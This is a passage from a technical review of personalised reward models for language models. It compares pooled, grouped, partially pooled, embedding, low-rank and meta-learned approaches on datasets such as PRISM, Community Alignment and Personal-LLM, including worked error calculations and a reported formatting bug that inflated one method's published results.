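| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The pooled model's 31.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually ranked the wrong answer first for these users. PAFO improved on the personalised model for both the minority and the majority, but it achieved only about a third of the specialists' gain for the minority. A developer who knew which users were in the minority could serve them much better by sending them to the specialist.

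The evidence that PAFO beats simple reweighting is weaker. The Personal-LLM minority has 15 users with 20 test picks each, so the difference between 73.3% and 75.0% is five picks. The researchers also gave minority picks at most 1.3 times the normal weight, which is a small correction for a group that makes up 15% of users.

### One shared starting point instead of group models

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) question whether each group needs its own model. They use *federated learning*, in which people's data stay on their own devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few people, each device trains it on its owner's comparisons, and the server averages the results. Afterwards, each person's device trains the shared model a little further on that person's data.

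In the main experiment, 40 simulated people compared answers that were either elementary or at PhD level, and either humorous or not. They formed four groups of ten, one for each combination of tastes. Training lasted 200 rounds, with five people per round and 30 training steps on each device. The baselines were a pooled model trained centrally and a separate centrally trained model for each true group. A repeat of the experiment used groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, in which the two larger groups preferred elementary answers. The table gives accuracy before and after ten steps of personal training.

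| Starting model | Equal groups | Unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, trained centrally | 50.5% → 52.2% | 59.9% → 60.5% |
| One for each true group | 92.2% → 91.5% | 92.1% → 91.5% |
| Shared, federated | 50.4% → 93.5% | 61.8% → 61.8% |
| Shared, federated, balanced sampling | – | 55.0% → 92.4% |

With equal groups, the shared federated model starts out as useless as the pooled one, but after ten steps it does slightly better than the models built for the true groups. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a reward model must learn both to detect whether an answer is funny, which is the same task for everyone, and whether the person wants it to be, which varies. When each device trains alone for 30 steps, its model learns both. Averaging the models then reinforces the humour detection and cancels out the opposing preferences. In central training, the same batch contains opposite choices,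 so the model never properly separates the two tasks.

Because of the cancellation, the shared federated model gives both options in a pair nearly equal rewards. When it ranks a pair wrongly for someone, the average reward gap is only 2.3 in the wrong direction, compared with 15.8 for the centrally pooled model. Ten steps of personal training corrected 92% of the shared model's mistakes but only 21% of the pooled model's. The region around the shared model is also *flat*, meaning that the direction of improvement changes little after a step, so successive steps add up instead of undoing one another. A further test supports this explanation, since the shared model's advantage grew as devices trained for more steps before averaging and largely disappeared when the steps were ten times smaller.

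Opposing preferences no longer cancel out when the groups are unequal. Thirty people now prefer elementary answers and ten prefer PhD-level ones, so the average reflects the majority's preference. A model that always followed the majority on difficulty, and followed either group on humour, would be right 62.5% of the time, close to the 61.8% observed. When the pooled model is wrong, its reward gap averages 27. Personal training almost always moves these gaps in the right direction, but ten steps correct only 2% of the mistakes.

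The researchers corrected this by choosing one person from each group in every round, plus one more at random. The average wrong gap fell to 3.7, and accuracy after ten steps rose to 92.4%. Their full method, FedGD, does the same without needing the groups in advance. In the first half of training, the server keeps several temporary models and repeatedly assigns each person to the one that best predicts their held-back comparisons. It then discards these models and trains a new shared one, sampling the discovered groups equally. With four temporary models, FedGD recovered the true groups exactly. With two, it found only the split on difficulty, but accuracy still reached 91.0% because difficulty was the only taste that split people into unequal numbers.

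Longer training also reduced the problem. With unequal groups, 400 rounds of ordinary federated training reached 90.6% after ten personal steps and 93.8% after 80, so imbalance slowed learning but did not prevent it. The lead over group models is also uncertain. With equal groups in the longer run, it was only 0.3 points after ten personal steps but 3.1 points after 80.

The next experiment used data from 34 real annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. After 240 steps of personal training, FedGD reached 64.4% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for ordinary federated learning, 61.0% for central pooling and 57.1% for a method that keeps a separate model for each discovered cluster. The lead over ordinary federated learning is about 24 of 1,700 test comparisons in a single run. With a larger language model, Gemma-2B, FedGD reached 72.4% and ordinary federated learning 71.5%, so the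 choice of language model mattered far more than balancing the groups.

Before any personal training, the shared model correctly predicted real annotators' choices about 61% of the time, because people often agree about which summary is better. The simulated annotators disagreed on every pair, so personal training had much more to correct. Each simulated annotator also had about 1,200 training comparisons, far more than a typical annotator in Community Alignment.

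### What grouping offers and what it costs

The main advantage of group calibration is that it needs little data from each person. In the mixture example, two picks were enough to put 98% of the weight on Ana's group, and the model could then use what it had learned from the group's other members to predict her preferences. Learning them from scratch would take far more picks.

Measuring accuracy for each group can also reveal failures that are easy to miss in the overall figure. The pooled model's accuracy on DSP was 71.7% overall but 31.5% for the minority. However, neither per-group checks nor max-min training can reveal harm to a group that nobody thought to list.

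Choosing the groups is therefore a large part of the work, and a grouping that suits one question may be useless for another. Defining groups by more characteristics soon leaves too few people in each. Occhipinti and colleagues' categories of gender, age, race and education give 144 combinations, so even Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators would average only 25 per group.

Letting an algorithm find the groups avoids that choice, but the groups can be hard to interpret. Clustering people by heart rate, for example, would put Femi and Greta together, although they like opposite answers.

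Some people won't fit any group. The minority in Personal-LLM contains the users with the rarest preferences, who may have no preferences in common. A specialist trained on two people with opposite tastes would have the same problem as a pooled model. Lin and Wei suggest describing a person as a combination of several communities, and MiCRo's weights can similarly mix several heads. But a mixture can use only what its heads have learned. If they reward only brevity and detail, no set of weights will make the model reward the comfort that Carla wants.

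## Calibration per person and partial pooling

A reward model fitted to Carla's own ratings could learn that she wants comfort, but she may give only a few ratings, and so few are mostly noise. A simple calculation shows how many ratings someone must give before a model fitted only to their ratings outperforms a shared one.

### The error of pooled, grouped and separate models

Suppose a developer wants to know how much each person prefers a short reply to a long one. This preference varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04). Each time someone rates a pair of replies, the rating equals their true preference plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 (a variance of 1). Because the noise is five times as large as the typical difference between people, the developer learns very little about a person from one rating.

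A pooled model predicts the population average for everyone. If the developer has ratings from so many people that this average is practically exact, the only remaining error comes from how much each person differs from it. The average squared error is then the taste variance, 0.04, and more data won't reduce it. A separate model for each person uses the average of that person's own n ratings, which has an average squared error of 1/n. The two errors are equal when n is the noise variance divided by the taste variance, which here is 1/0.04, or 25 ratings.

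A group model gives each person their group's average. If the grouping explains 10% of the variation between people, the other 90% remains as error, so the error falls only from 0.04 to 0.036. A separate model then needs 28 ratings to do better, instead of 25. A grouping that explained half the variation would lower the error to 0.02 and raise the number of ratings needed to 50.

Even 10% may be optimistic for demographic groups. Raj compared six characteristics of PRISM raters, including age, education and politics, with their baselines and sensitivities. Only the link between gender and baseline remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

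The figure of 25 depends on the invented variances. Picks carry less information than ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pick between two nearly equal answers is about as informative as a rating with a noise variance of 4, which would raise the crossing point to 100 picks. But some tastes vary much more between people. Ana's and Ben's reward gaps of +2 and −2 have a variance of 4, a hundred times the value used here, so a few picks are enough to tell them apart.

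### Partial pooling

A developer doesn't have to choose between the person's data and the population's. Partial pooling combines them:

estimate = w × (the person's own average) + (1 − w) × (the population average)

w = n × 0.04 / (n × 0.04 + 1)

The taste variance is 0.04 and the noise variance is 1. The weight w on the person's own data rises from 0.17 at 5 ratings to 0.5 at 25 and 0.9 at 225. With n ratings, the average squared error is w²/n + (1 − w)² × 0.04. The first term comes from noise in the person's ratings and the second from pulling the estimate toward the population.

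| Ratings from the person | Weight on own data | Pooled error | Separate error | Partial-pooling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.0400 | 0.2000 | 0.0333 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0080 |
| 225 | 0.90 | 0.0400 | 0.0044 | 0.0040 |

Partial pooling has the lowest average error in every row. Pulling each person's estimate toward their group's average instead of the population's would lower the error slightly more. With a grouping that explains 10% of the variation, the error at 25 ratings would fall from 0.0200 to 0.0189.

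The developer has to estimate the taste variance from the data, an approach statisticians call *empirical Bayes*. If everyone gives 25 ratings, the variance of people's averages will be about 0.08. Noise contributes 1/25, or 0.04, and taste contributes the rest. In Raj's simulation of 1,394 raters, estimating the variance rather than knowing it increased the error by only about 0.2%.

The benefit over a pooled model is w × 0.04, so a developer can forecast it from a small pilot study. A version of this formula predicted that partial pooling would reduce the error on PRISM by 8.43%, and the actual reduction was 8.58%. It failed badly on MultiPref, where it predicted a reduction of 17.96% and the actual reduction was 0.47%. The formula assumes numerical ratings with roughly bell-shaped variation, but MultiPref uses five levels of preference.

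When a separate baseline and sensitivity were fitted for each PRISM rater, it took 20 ratings per person to match the pooled model. Partial pooling did better than the pooled model with 5 or more ratings per person, but worse with about 3. Partial pooling can't do worse on average if the developer knows the variances and the model is right, but three ratings are probably too few to estimate a person's baseline and sensitivity and the uncertainty in both. Raj recommends using the pooled model until a person has given five ratings.

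### What partial pooling does to unusual people

For someone two standard deviations from the mean, the true figure differs from the average by 0.4. The pooled model's squared error for this person is 0.16, four times the population's average. An estimate from their own ratings therefore becomes more accurate than the pooled model's after about 6 ratings instead of 25.

Partial pooling helps this person at first. At 5 ratings its error is 0.117, compared with 0.2 for their own data alone. From 13 ratings on, it does worse than their own data alone. At 25 ratings its error is 0.05, compared with 0.04 for their own data alone, and the pull toward the population accounts for 0.04 of that 0.05.

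If tastes follow a bell curve and each person has given 25 ratings, about 8% of people are so far from the mean that a model fitted only to their own data would serve them better than partial pooling. Another 44% are so close to the mean that the pooled model would also serve them better than partial pooling. Partial pooling is still the best single rule for everyone, because the developer doesn't know in advance which people are in which group.

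Two methods with similar squared error can differ greatly in how often they rank replies correctly. Suppose the average person prefers the short reply by 0.3 and Greta is at −0.1, so she prefers the long one. After 25 ratings, a separate model fitted only to her ratings ranks the replies correctly 69% of the time. Partial pooling ranks them correctly only 16% of the time, because her ratings have to average below −0.3 to outweigh everyone else's preference. With partial pooling, she would need to give 75 ratings for the model to have an even chance of ranking the replies correctly.

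Pulling estimates toward the majority is reasonable given what the developer can see. Of the people whose first 25 ratings average −0.1, about three quarters really do prefer the short reply, and their average is low because of noise. Greta is one of the others, so the same rule gives the wrong result for her.

On PRISM, partial pooling predicted ratings better than the pooled model for 71.9% of people and worse for 28.1%. Extreme raters gain the most when a developer replaces the pooled average with partial pooling, and people near the average are the ones who can lose. Many of the 28.1% may therefore be ordinary raters, or people whose test ratings happened to be odd. Raj describes the result as the usual trade-off, in which the method suits most people but is wrong for rare, extreme raters, but that explanation seems misplaced for this comparison. The comparison with separate fits is more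 relevant to extreme raters, and partial pooling did better than separate fits for 77.3% of people.

Raj also warns that if underrepresented groups tend to give fewer ratings, partial pooling will pull their members' estimates more strongly toward the majority. The calculation supports this concern, since 83% of the estimate for a person with 5 ratings comes from the population.

Partial pooling pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, which can hide a reversed bodily response. Suppose the average person's heart speeds up by nearly 4 beats a minute for each unit of value, while Femi's slows by 4. A weight of 0.5 on the group average gives him an estimated sensitivity of about zero, so the developer would treat him as a non-responder. It would be safer to establish the direction first and use partial pooling only for the size of the response.

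### From one taste to a whole reward model

People differ in more than their taste for short replies. If the same variance of 0.04 in their rewards came from ten independent tastes, a separate model for each person would have to estimate ten numbers, far fewer than a neural network has to adjust, and would need about 250 ratings from that person to match the pooled model.

Most personal reward models therefore share as much as they can across users. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, in which the reward depends on some parameters that everyone shares and some that belong to one user. Developers fit both kinds on data from an initial set of users, then adapt only the personal parameters for each new user. The main designs differ in which parameters they make personal.

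| Design | Shared | Personal | What a new user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | At most the underlying language model | A reward model | Hundreds of comparisons or more |
| User embeddings | The reward model | A list of numbers | Enough comparisons to fit the list |
| Variational preference learning | An encoder and the reward model | A probability distribution over such lists | Answers to about 2–8 questions |
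| Low-rank basis | A few basic reward functions | A weight for each function | About 4–50 comparisons in tests |
| Uncertainty-aware factorisation | An encoder and basic reward functions | A distribution that determines the weights | A small set of comparisons |
| Meta-learning | Basic reward functions and starting weights | Adjusted weights | A few comparisons |
| Generative reward models | A language model that writes and applies criteria | Written criteria | Some past preferences |

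### Separate models and user embeddings

A separate model for each person can learn any taste, including one nobody else has, but it can't use other people's data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compared separate models with a method that shares basic reward functions. The separate models needed about 25 times as much data from each person to perform equally well. Language models simulated most of the users, and each simulated user had two simple traits, such as a preference for concise replies. Shared functions can easily represent traits like these, so the saving in data could be smaller for people with unusual tastes.

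A *user embedding* is a list of numbers that represents one person. The reward model takes it as an extra input, so the score becomes r(x, y, e_i), where e_i is person i's list. Training adjusts the reward model and everyone's lists together. People who make similar choices tend to end up with similar lists, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to another. Xie, Wu and colleagues note in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) that recommender systems make up for sparse feedback in the same way.

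A newcomer has no list yet, so the developer can either start them with the average list, which amounts to pooling, or keep the reward model fixed and fit a list to their comparisons.

### Variational preference learning

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to infer a person's list of numbers, z, from their comparisons, instead of fitting a new list for each person. A language model first converts each question and answer into numbers. For each comparison, an encoder combines the numbers for the preferred and rejected answers. An attention layer then merges all the person's comparisons into a mean and a variance for each number in z. The reward model samples a z from this distribution and uses it to score new answers.

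In training, the encoder sees some of a person's picks and the reward model must predict another. The algorithm maximises

average of ln P(pick given z) − KL(distribution of z ‖ prior)

where the *prior* is the distribution the model assumes before it has seen any of the person's picks. The KL term penalises the encoder for moving away from it. This works somewhat like partial pooling, because a few uninformative picks don't justify a large penalty.

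If the pull toward the prior is too strong, the encoder may return almost the same distribution for everyone, and the model becomes a pooled one. This failure is known as *posterior collapse*, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a risk when feedback is sparse.

Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different people. An AI trained on all of these rewards could concentrate on the people whose rewards were largest. In simulated robot tasks, they replaced each reward with the average chance that the person would prefer that outcome to the others. This is a Borda count for one person. It puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also discards what little information the comparisons contain about who has more at stake.

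### A low-rank basis with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that everyone's reward is a blend of a few basic reward functions:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y)

Here R_1 to R_B are the B shared functions, called the *basis*, and w_i1 to w_iB are person i's weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. If the rewards are put in a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible answer, every row is a weighted average of the same B rows. Mathematicians call such a table *low-rank*, which gives the method its name.

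Suppose the three functions reward brevity, detail and comfort, and each reply about sleep scores 3 on its own quality and 0 on the other two. If Carla's weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the short reply gets 0.6, the detailed one 0.3 and the comforting one 2.1. The model predicts that she will choose the comforting reply over the short one 82% of the time. Real basis functions have no such labels, because the algorithm learns the functions from the comparisons.

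In the experiments, an existing reward model converts each answer into 4,096 numbers, and each basis function is a weighted sum of these numbers. The algorithm fits the functions and the users' weights together. It averages the loss within each person before summing across people, so someone who made 100 comparisons has no more influence than someone who made 10. For a new user, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only that user's B weights. New users supplied about 4 comparisons each on PRISM and 50 each on the Reddit summaries.

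Sharing a basis leaves less to learn about each person, but it is not partial pooling. LoRe fits a newcomer's weights to their comparisons without pulling those weights toward the average user's. With only four comparisons, the weights can be very noisy. This may partly explain why Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, and Rezk and colleagues found LoRe less accurate than a pooled model on PRISM, although Bose and colleagues had reported large gains there.

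Shenfeld and colleagues use the same blend but allow any weights, including negative ones, which represent a person disliking what a function rewards. They also penalize large weights. When a user's weights are uncertain, the penalty pulls them toward zero, which means indifference between all answers, rather than toward what most people like. With 40 comparisons per person, using more than six functions brought little further improvement.

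Their method also needs data in which several people judge the same pairs. Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, the researchers had language models supply extra judgements, for a total of 50 per prompt. The resulting basis may partly reflect how those models simulate differences between people.

A basis, like a mixture of heads, can't represent a taste that none of its functions measures. Adding functions reduces this risk but leaves more weights to estimate for each new person.

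### Allowing for uncertainty in the weights

Two people can have the same estimated weights even if one has made 5 comparisons and the other 500. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks this difference by inferring a probability distribution over each person's weights. The method takes several copies of a language model, each trained for a different reward, and merges them into a personal model in proportions based on the distribution's average. In simulations, 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated users followed the method's assumptions, so real people's weights could easily fall outside the intervals more often.

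Lee and colleagues combine a basis with an encoder. The encoder turns each comparison into a bell curve with a mean m and a variance v, and the method merges them:

mean = Σ(m/v) / Σ(1/v), variance = 1 / Σ(1/v)

More certain comparisons count for more. Each person and each basis function has a bell curve, and the system gives more weight to functions whose curves are closer to the person's. This takes no fitting, so the system can calculate a newcomer's weights in one pass.

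Predictions also become more cautious when the basis functions disagree. The chance of choosing A over B is about

σ(d / √(1 + πs²/8))

where d is the weighted average of the functions' reward gaps and s² is their weighted variance. Suppose two functions have equal weight, one favouring A by 3 and the other favouring B by 1. The average gap is 1, which would normally give A a 73% chance. The variance is 4, so the formula lowers it to 65%. The adjustment also weakens the training signal from such pairs.

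The method misses some uncertainty because the merged variance depends on how many comparisons there are and how certain each one is, but not on whether they agree. Someone who chose formal replies five times and casual ones five times could therefore appear as well understood as someone who chose formal replies ten times. The second formula may still give a cautious estimate for the first person if their weight is spread across several functions. But it would do the same for someone with a stable preference for a blend of styles, even after 500 comparisons.

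### Meta-learning for new users

*Meta-learning* trains a model so that it will be easy to adapt. Cai and colleagues apply it to a blend of two basic reward functions. They split each training user's comparisons into a small part, 10%, and a large part. Starting from weights w₀ that everyone shares, the algorithm takes one step to improve its predictions on the small part:

w_i = w₀ − α × (slope of person i's loss at w₀)

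where α is the step size. It then tests the adjusted weights on the large part and changes both w₀ and the reward functions so that the next adjustment will work better. In other words, it rewards a starting point for how well the model predicts after the step, not before it. A newcomer's comparisons go through the same short adjustment.

Taking only a few training steps from a shared starting point keeps the estimates for people with little data close to the population. This resembles partial pooling, but the developer sets the strength of the pull toward the population by choosing the number and size of the steps, instead of calculating it from how much people differ.

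Cai and colleagues also give more influence in training to people whose choices the model still predicts poorly after adjustment. This could help minority users, but it also gives more influence to people who choose at random. Among new users on PRISM, accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% rose only slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

That low figure doesn't prove that the model tends to predict the opposite of what these people prefer. If each person had nine test comparisons, about half of PRISM's median of 19, and the model were 65% accurate for everyone, accuracy for the lowest-scoring 10% of people would average about 37% by chance alone. Identifying people whose preferences the model consistently mispredicts would take more comparisons per person.

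### Reward models that write a person's criteria

A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement before giving a score. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains one to turn a person's past preferences into a description of that person and a scoring guide for the situation. For Ana's question about sleep, the guide might raise a reply's score for offering one or two things to try tonight and lower it for including background on sleep cycles. If Ana wants more detail when she asks about a contract, the model can write a different guide for that question.

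When used, P-GenRM combines several scoring guides for the person with the preferences of similar users, whom it has grouped into prototypes. Drawing on similar users is a form of partial pooling toward a discovered group. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also uses written descriptions. According to Cai and colleagues, the method reasons about a user's earlier choices, writes a persona from them and uses it to guide a language model's judgements.

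A developer could show people their written criteria and let them correct mistakes, which is hardly possible with a list of weights. The criteria can also include a taste that no other user has, so Carla wouldn't depend on a comfort function learned from someone else's data. But many descriptions can fit the same few choices. The language model has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions about people, and a fluent persona can look much better supported than it is.

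### Choosing what to ask a newcomer

A developer can learn more from a new user's first few comparisons by choosing pairs that people disagree about. Nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a garbled one, so asking a new user to compare those two teaches the developer almost nothing about that user in particular.

Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict from what they know so far about the person's weights. If Ana's earlier choices show her preference on length but not on formality, the next pair should contrast a formal reply with a casual one of similar length. The system can generate such a pair. With simulated users, the model learned as much from 15 questions chosen this way as from more than 40 random ones. Poddar and colleagues similarly select the questions whose answers should reveal most about z, which halved the number needed in simulated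 robot tasks.

Simulated users answer every question patiently and by a fixed rule, so the savings may be smaller with people. An extremely formal reply may also put off someone who likes moderate formality. Both methods look for uncertainty only among the tastes the model can already represent, so their questions won't uncover others.

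## Do per-person reward models predict people better?

Much of the evidence for personal reward models comes from simulated users, who have fixed tastes and never contradict themselves. The gains with real people are smaller and sometimes vanish. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on two synthetic datasets and one from real people, which makes the contrast easy to see.

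### Eight methods on three datasets

In P-SOUPS, six simulated users have opposing preferences about expertise, amount of information and style. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models simulate the users. The remaining dataset contains the choices of the five annotators who compared the most summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of unseen choices that each method predicted correctly with its largest training set.

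| Method | P-SOUPS (simulated) | Personal-LLM (simulated) | Reddit summaries (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51 | 62 | 65 |
| Pooled | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Pooled, with the user's ID added to the question | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| Separate model for each person | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| User embeddings | 86 | 88 | 68 |
| Variational preference learning | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| Group preference optimization (meta-learning) | 51 | 81 | 59 |
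| Language model shown three past choices | 48 | 51 | 49 |

On P-SOUPS, the pooled model does no better than guessing because users' opposite choices cancel out. Dong and colleagues report that methods differ by up to 36 percentage points, which is about the gap between user embeddings and the methods that perform at chance. They also find that user embeddings beat separate models by up to 6 points, and they attribute this to learning from all users at once.

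For the real annotators, user embeddings were only 4 points ahead of the pooled model, and separate models were 2 points behind it. With 1,000 training comparisons, the pooled model beat both.

On P-SOUPS, separate models did better than user embeddings when data were scarce, even though that is when sharing data should help most. With 1,000 comparisons, separate models reached 74% and user embeddings 55%. With 10,000, user embeddings were ahead, 83% to 79%. A shared model may need a lot of data to learn that the same answer can be good for one user and bad for another.

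Sharing also made predictions worse for one simulated user in Personal-LLM, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, user embeddings 57% and a separate model 71%. User embeddings did better than separate models for six of the other seven users, so their average was higher despite the worse result for this user.

On Personal-LLM, group preference optimization predicted 83% of new users' choices from 30 comparisons each, while the pooled model predicted 74%. But Personal-LLM creates new users by blending the reward models that simulate its existing users, which probably makes the new users' preferences easy to learn. Dong and colleagues didn't test new users on the Reddit data, where the method did worse than pooling even for annotators seen in training.

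### Room for personalization

Dong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the *room for personalization*, their term for the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of people's own choices. That consistency limits how accurate any model can be, because a model can't reliably predict a choice that the person would make differently next time.

The same rate of repeated choices can imply different ceilings on accuracy. In the small retest with questions from people's own ChatGPT history, participants repeated 68% of their choices. If every comparison were equally hard, they would choose their preferred answer 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a perfect personal model would be right equally often. If they instead had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and none on the rest, they would also repeat 68% of their choices, but a perfect model would be right only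 68% of the time. A perfect personal model would therefore beat a pooled model with 65% accuracy by between 3 and 15 points.

Nobody measured the Reddit annotators' consistency, but Dong and colleagues suggest that it is unlikely to exceed 0.9, by analogy with the reliability of good questionnaires. The majority verdict matched each annotator's choices between 81% and 87% of the time. If consistency is at most 0.9, personalisation could add 3 to 9 points to a model that always predicted the majority correctly. The actual pooled model was right only 64% of the time, so most of its errors seem to concern preferences that the annotators share, and a better pooled model would help them more than personal models would.

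### The cost in safety and reasoning

Further training can damage a reward model's existing abilities. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that did well on RewardBench, a standard test that includes safety and reasoning, and trained it further on each dataset. They report losses of up to 20% and call this the *personalization tax*, but the detailed scores suggest a cause other than personalization.

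| Further training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 84 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70 | 58 |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82 | 77 |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83 | 75 |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88 | 83 |
| Reddit summaries, pooled | 87 | 83 |
| Reddit summaries, separate models | 93 | 84 |

The pooled model's scores fell more than the separate models' scores on every dataset. The drop was largest on P-SOUPS, where a pooled model has to learn from contradictory choices. So the drop seems to come from further training on narrow or conflicting data, and a developer who trained a pooled model on the same data instead of personal models would see a larger drop. The scores don't cover user embeddings, the most accurate method, so it isn't clear how much that method would lower them.

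### Reward Basis Decomposition

A personal reward model can beat an existing one without learning anything personal, because fitting it also teaches it what the people in the dataset have in common. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two effects. Like LoRe, their method blends a few shared reward functions, but it splits each person's weights into two parts:

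person i's weights = w̄ + δ_i

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_i is person i's departure from it. The weights can be negative. A penalty on large departures pulls each person's weights toward w̄, as in partial pooling. After fitting the model, the researchers set every δ_i to zero and checked how much accuracy changed.

The experiment used 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model, left unchanged, turned each answer into 4,096 numbers, and the method learned how to weigh them. The existing model alone predicted 64% of the annotators' unseen choices. The fitted model predicted 67%, but its personal terms changed accuracy by only −0.07 percentage points (±0.19), which is indistinguishable from zero.

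The whole gain therefore came from the shared part, which worked just as well for 60 people who were not in its training data. If the researchers had compared the complete model only with the existing model, they could easily have attributed the 3-point gain to personalisation.

Preferences that annotators share in one dataset may not hold in another. A shared direction fitted to PRISM predicted 60% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the existing reward model did. *PRISM-X* (2026) mentions, for example, that Reddit users prefer informality and PRISM's participants don't.

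The researchers looked for personal gains in several other ways:

- They varied the penalty on personal terms and removed it completely, with no benefit at any setting.
- They looked only at the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons, then at the 37 with at least 250, and again found no gain.
- They fitted personal terms for newcomers. With 5 comparisons each, this lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and with 50 it lowered it by 0.5.
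- On PRISM, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else.

They also checked that the method could find personal differences when they existed. They created 60 simulated users, each with about 240 comparisons, whose tastes conflicted on many of the same answers. On average, a reward fitted to a user predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points more accurately than a reward fitted to someone else. In a second check, they took the numbers representing PRISM's real answers and added an artificial difference in taste, with half of the users liking what the other half disliked. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

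### A formatting error behind earlier results

The same paper explains why its results for LoRe are much worse than those Bose and colleagues reported. In the code released with LoRe, a preprocessing step stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the reward model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could identify the rejected answer in every pair from this punctuation, and because the test data had the same flaw, its accuracy appeared very high.

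When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They say LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the formatting difference had affected the published figures. Eldagla and colleagues also corrected a second error, where the code used part of an internal layer instead of the existing model's scoring direction.

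On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe mostly memorised the training pairs, predicting 99.5% of those choices correctly but only 61% of unseen ones.

Low-rank personal models can still be useful. Rezk and colleagues also couldn't reproduce LoRe's advantage with the released code, so they wrote their own version and tested it on new people. After 100 comparisons from each person, it predicted 82.6% of their choices between Reddit summaries, compared with 73.7% for a pooled model. They describe the preferences in this data as binary and stylistic, which may make them much easier to learn than PRISM's. On PRISM, the pooled model predicted 77.9% of choices and the best personal method predicted 74.3%.

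### Why the personal terms added nothing

The people in PRISM and Community Alignment may have few lasting differences in taste. Repeating the questions would help settle this, but neither dataset was designed to do this. Still, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs, although most people prefer lists, which suggests some differences are real.

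Such a taste would hardly affect average accuracy. Suppose format decides one pair in ten. For the 18%, the pooled model gets 70% of those pairs wrong, while an ideal personal model would get 30% wrong. Personalisation would gain 4 points for these annotators but only 0.7 points overall. The experiment was precise enough to detect a gain of that size, but small errors in everyone else's personal terms could have cancelled it.

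The candidate answers may also have been too alike for people to express their tastes. This is plausible for PRISM, where the answers were also short, but less convincing for Community Alignment, where the opening answers were designed to express different values.

The features may be a bigger problem. The 4,096 numbers come from a reward model trained to judge general quality, and that training could discard differences that please some people and annoy others. The method can't find a taste that depends on differences missing from the numbers. Neither of the researchers' checks tests for this, because they defined the simulated users' tastes in terms of those same numbers and added the artificial PRISM taste to the numbers directly.

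Too few comparisons per person could explain the result on PRISM, but Community Alignment's annotators had nearly as many as the simulated users. The simulated users were much easier to learn from, though, because they had strong tastes and made no random choices. The taste added to PRISM was also extremely strong. Even at its weakest, it was about 32 times as large as the typical difference between two real answers along a randomly chosen direction. In 4,096 dimensions, that difference is typically about 1/64 of the total length of the difference between the answers, while the weakest added taste was half the typical total length. We can't tell from this test whether the method would have found a taste of realistic strength.

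Eldagla and colleagues say they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences. Their experiment makes it unlikely that many people in these datasets have strong tastes that a simple reading of those features would reveal, but it provides much less evidence about weak tastes or tastes the features leave out. The 4-point gain for Dong and colleagues' Reddit annotators is consistent with either possibility, because those annotators had far more data and the researchers retrained the language model instead of using fixed features.

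### Personal rankings of language models

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue in *Personalized Benchmarking* that individual differences are very large. They used votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) to rank 20 language models separately for each of 115 users. Each user had voted at least 25 times and, on average, had asked 59 different questions. The researchers then compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

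The average correlation was 0.04 when they ranked the models by Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, a system from chess. In the Elo system, every model starts with the same rating. After each vote, the winner gains and the loser gives up

32 × (1 − the winner's expected chance of winning)

points, so a surprising result changes the ratings more than an expected one.

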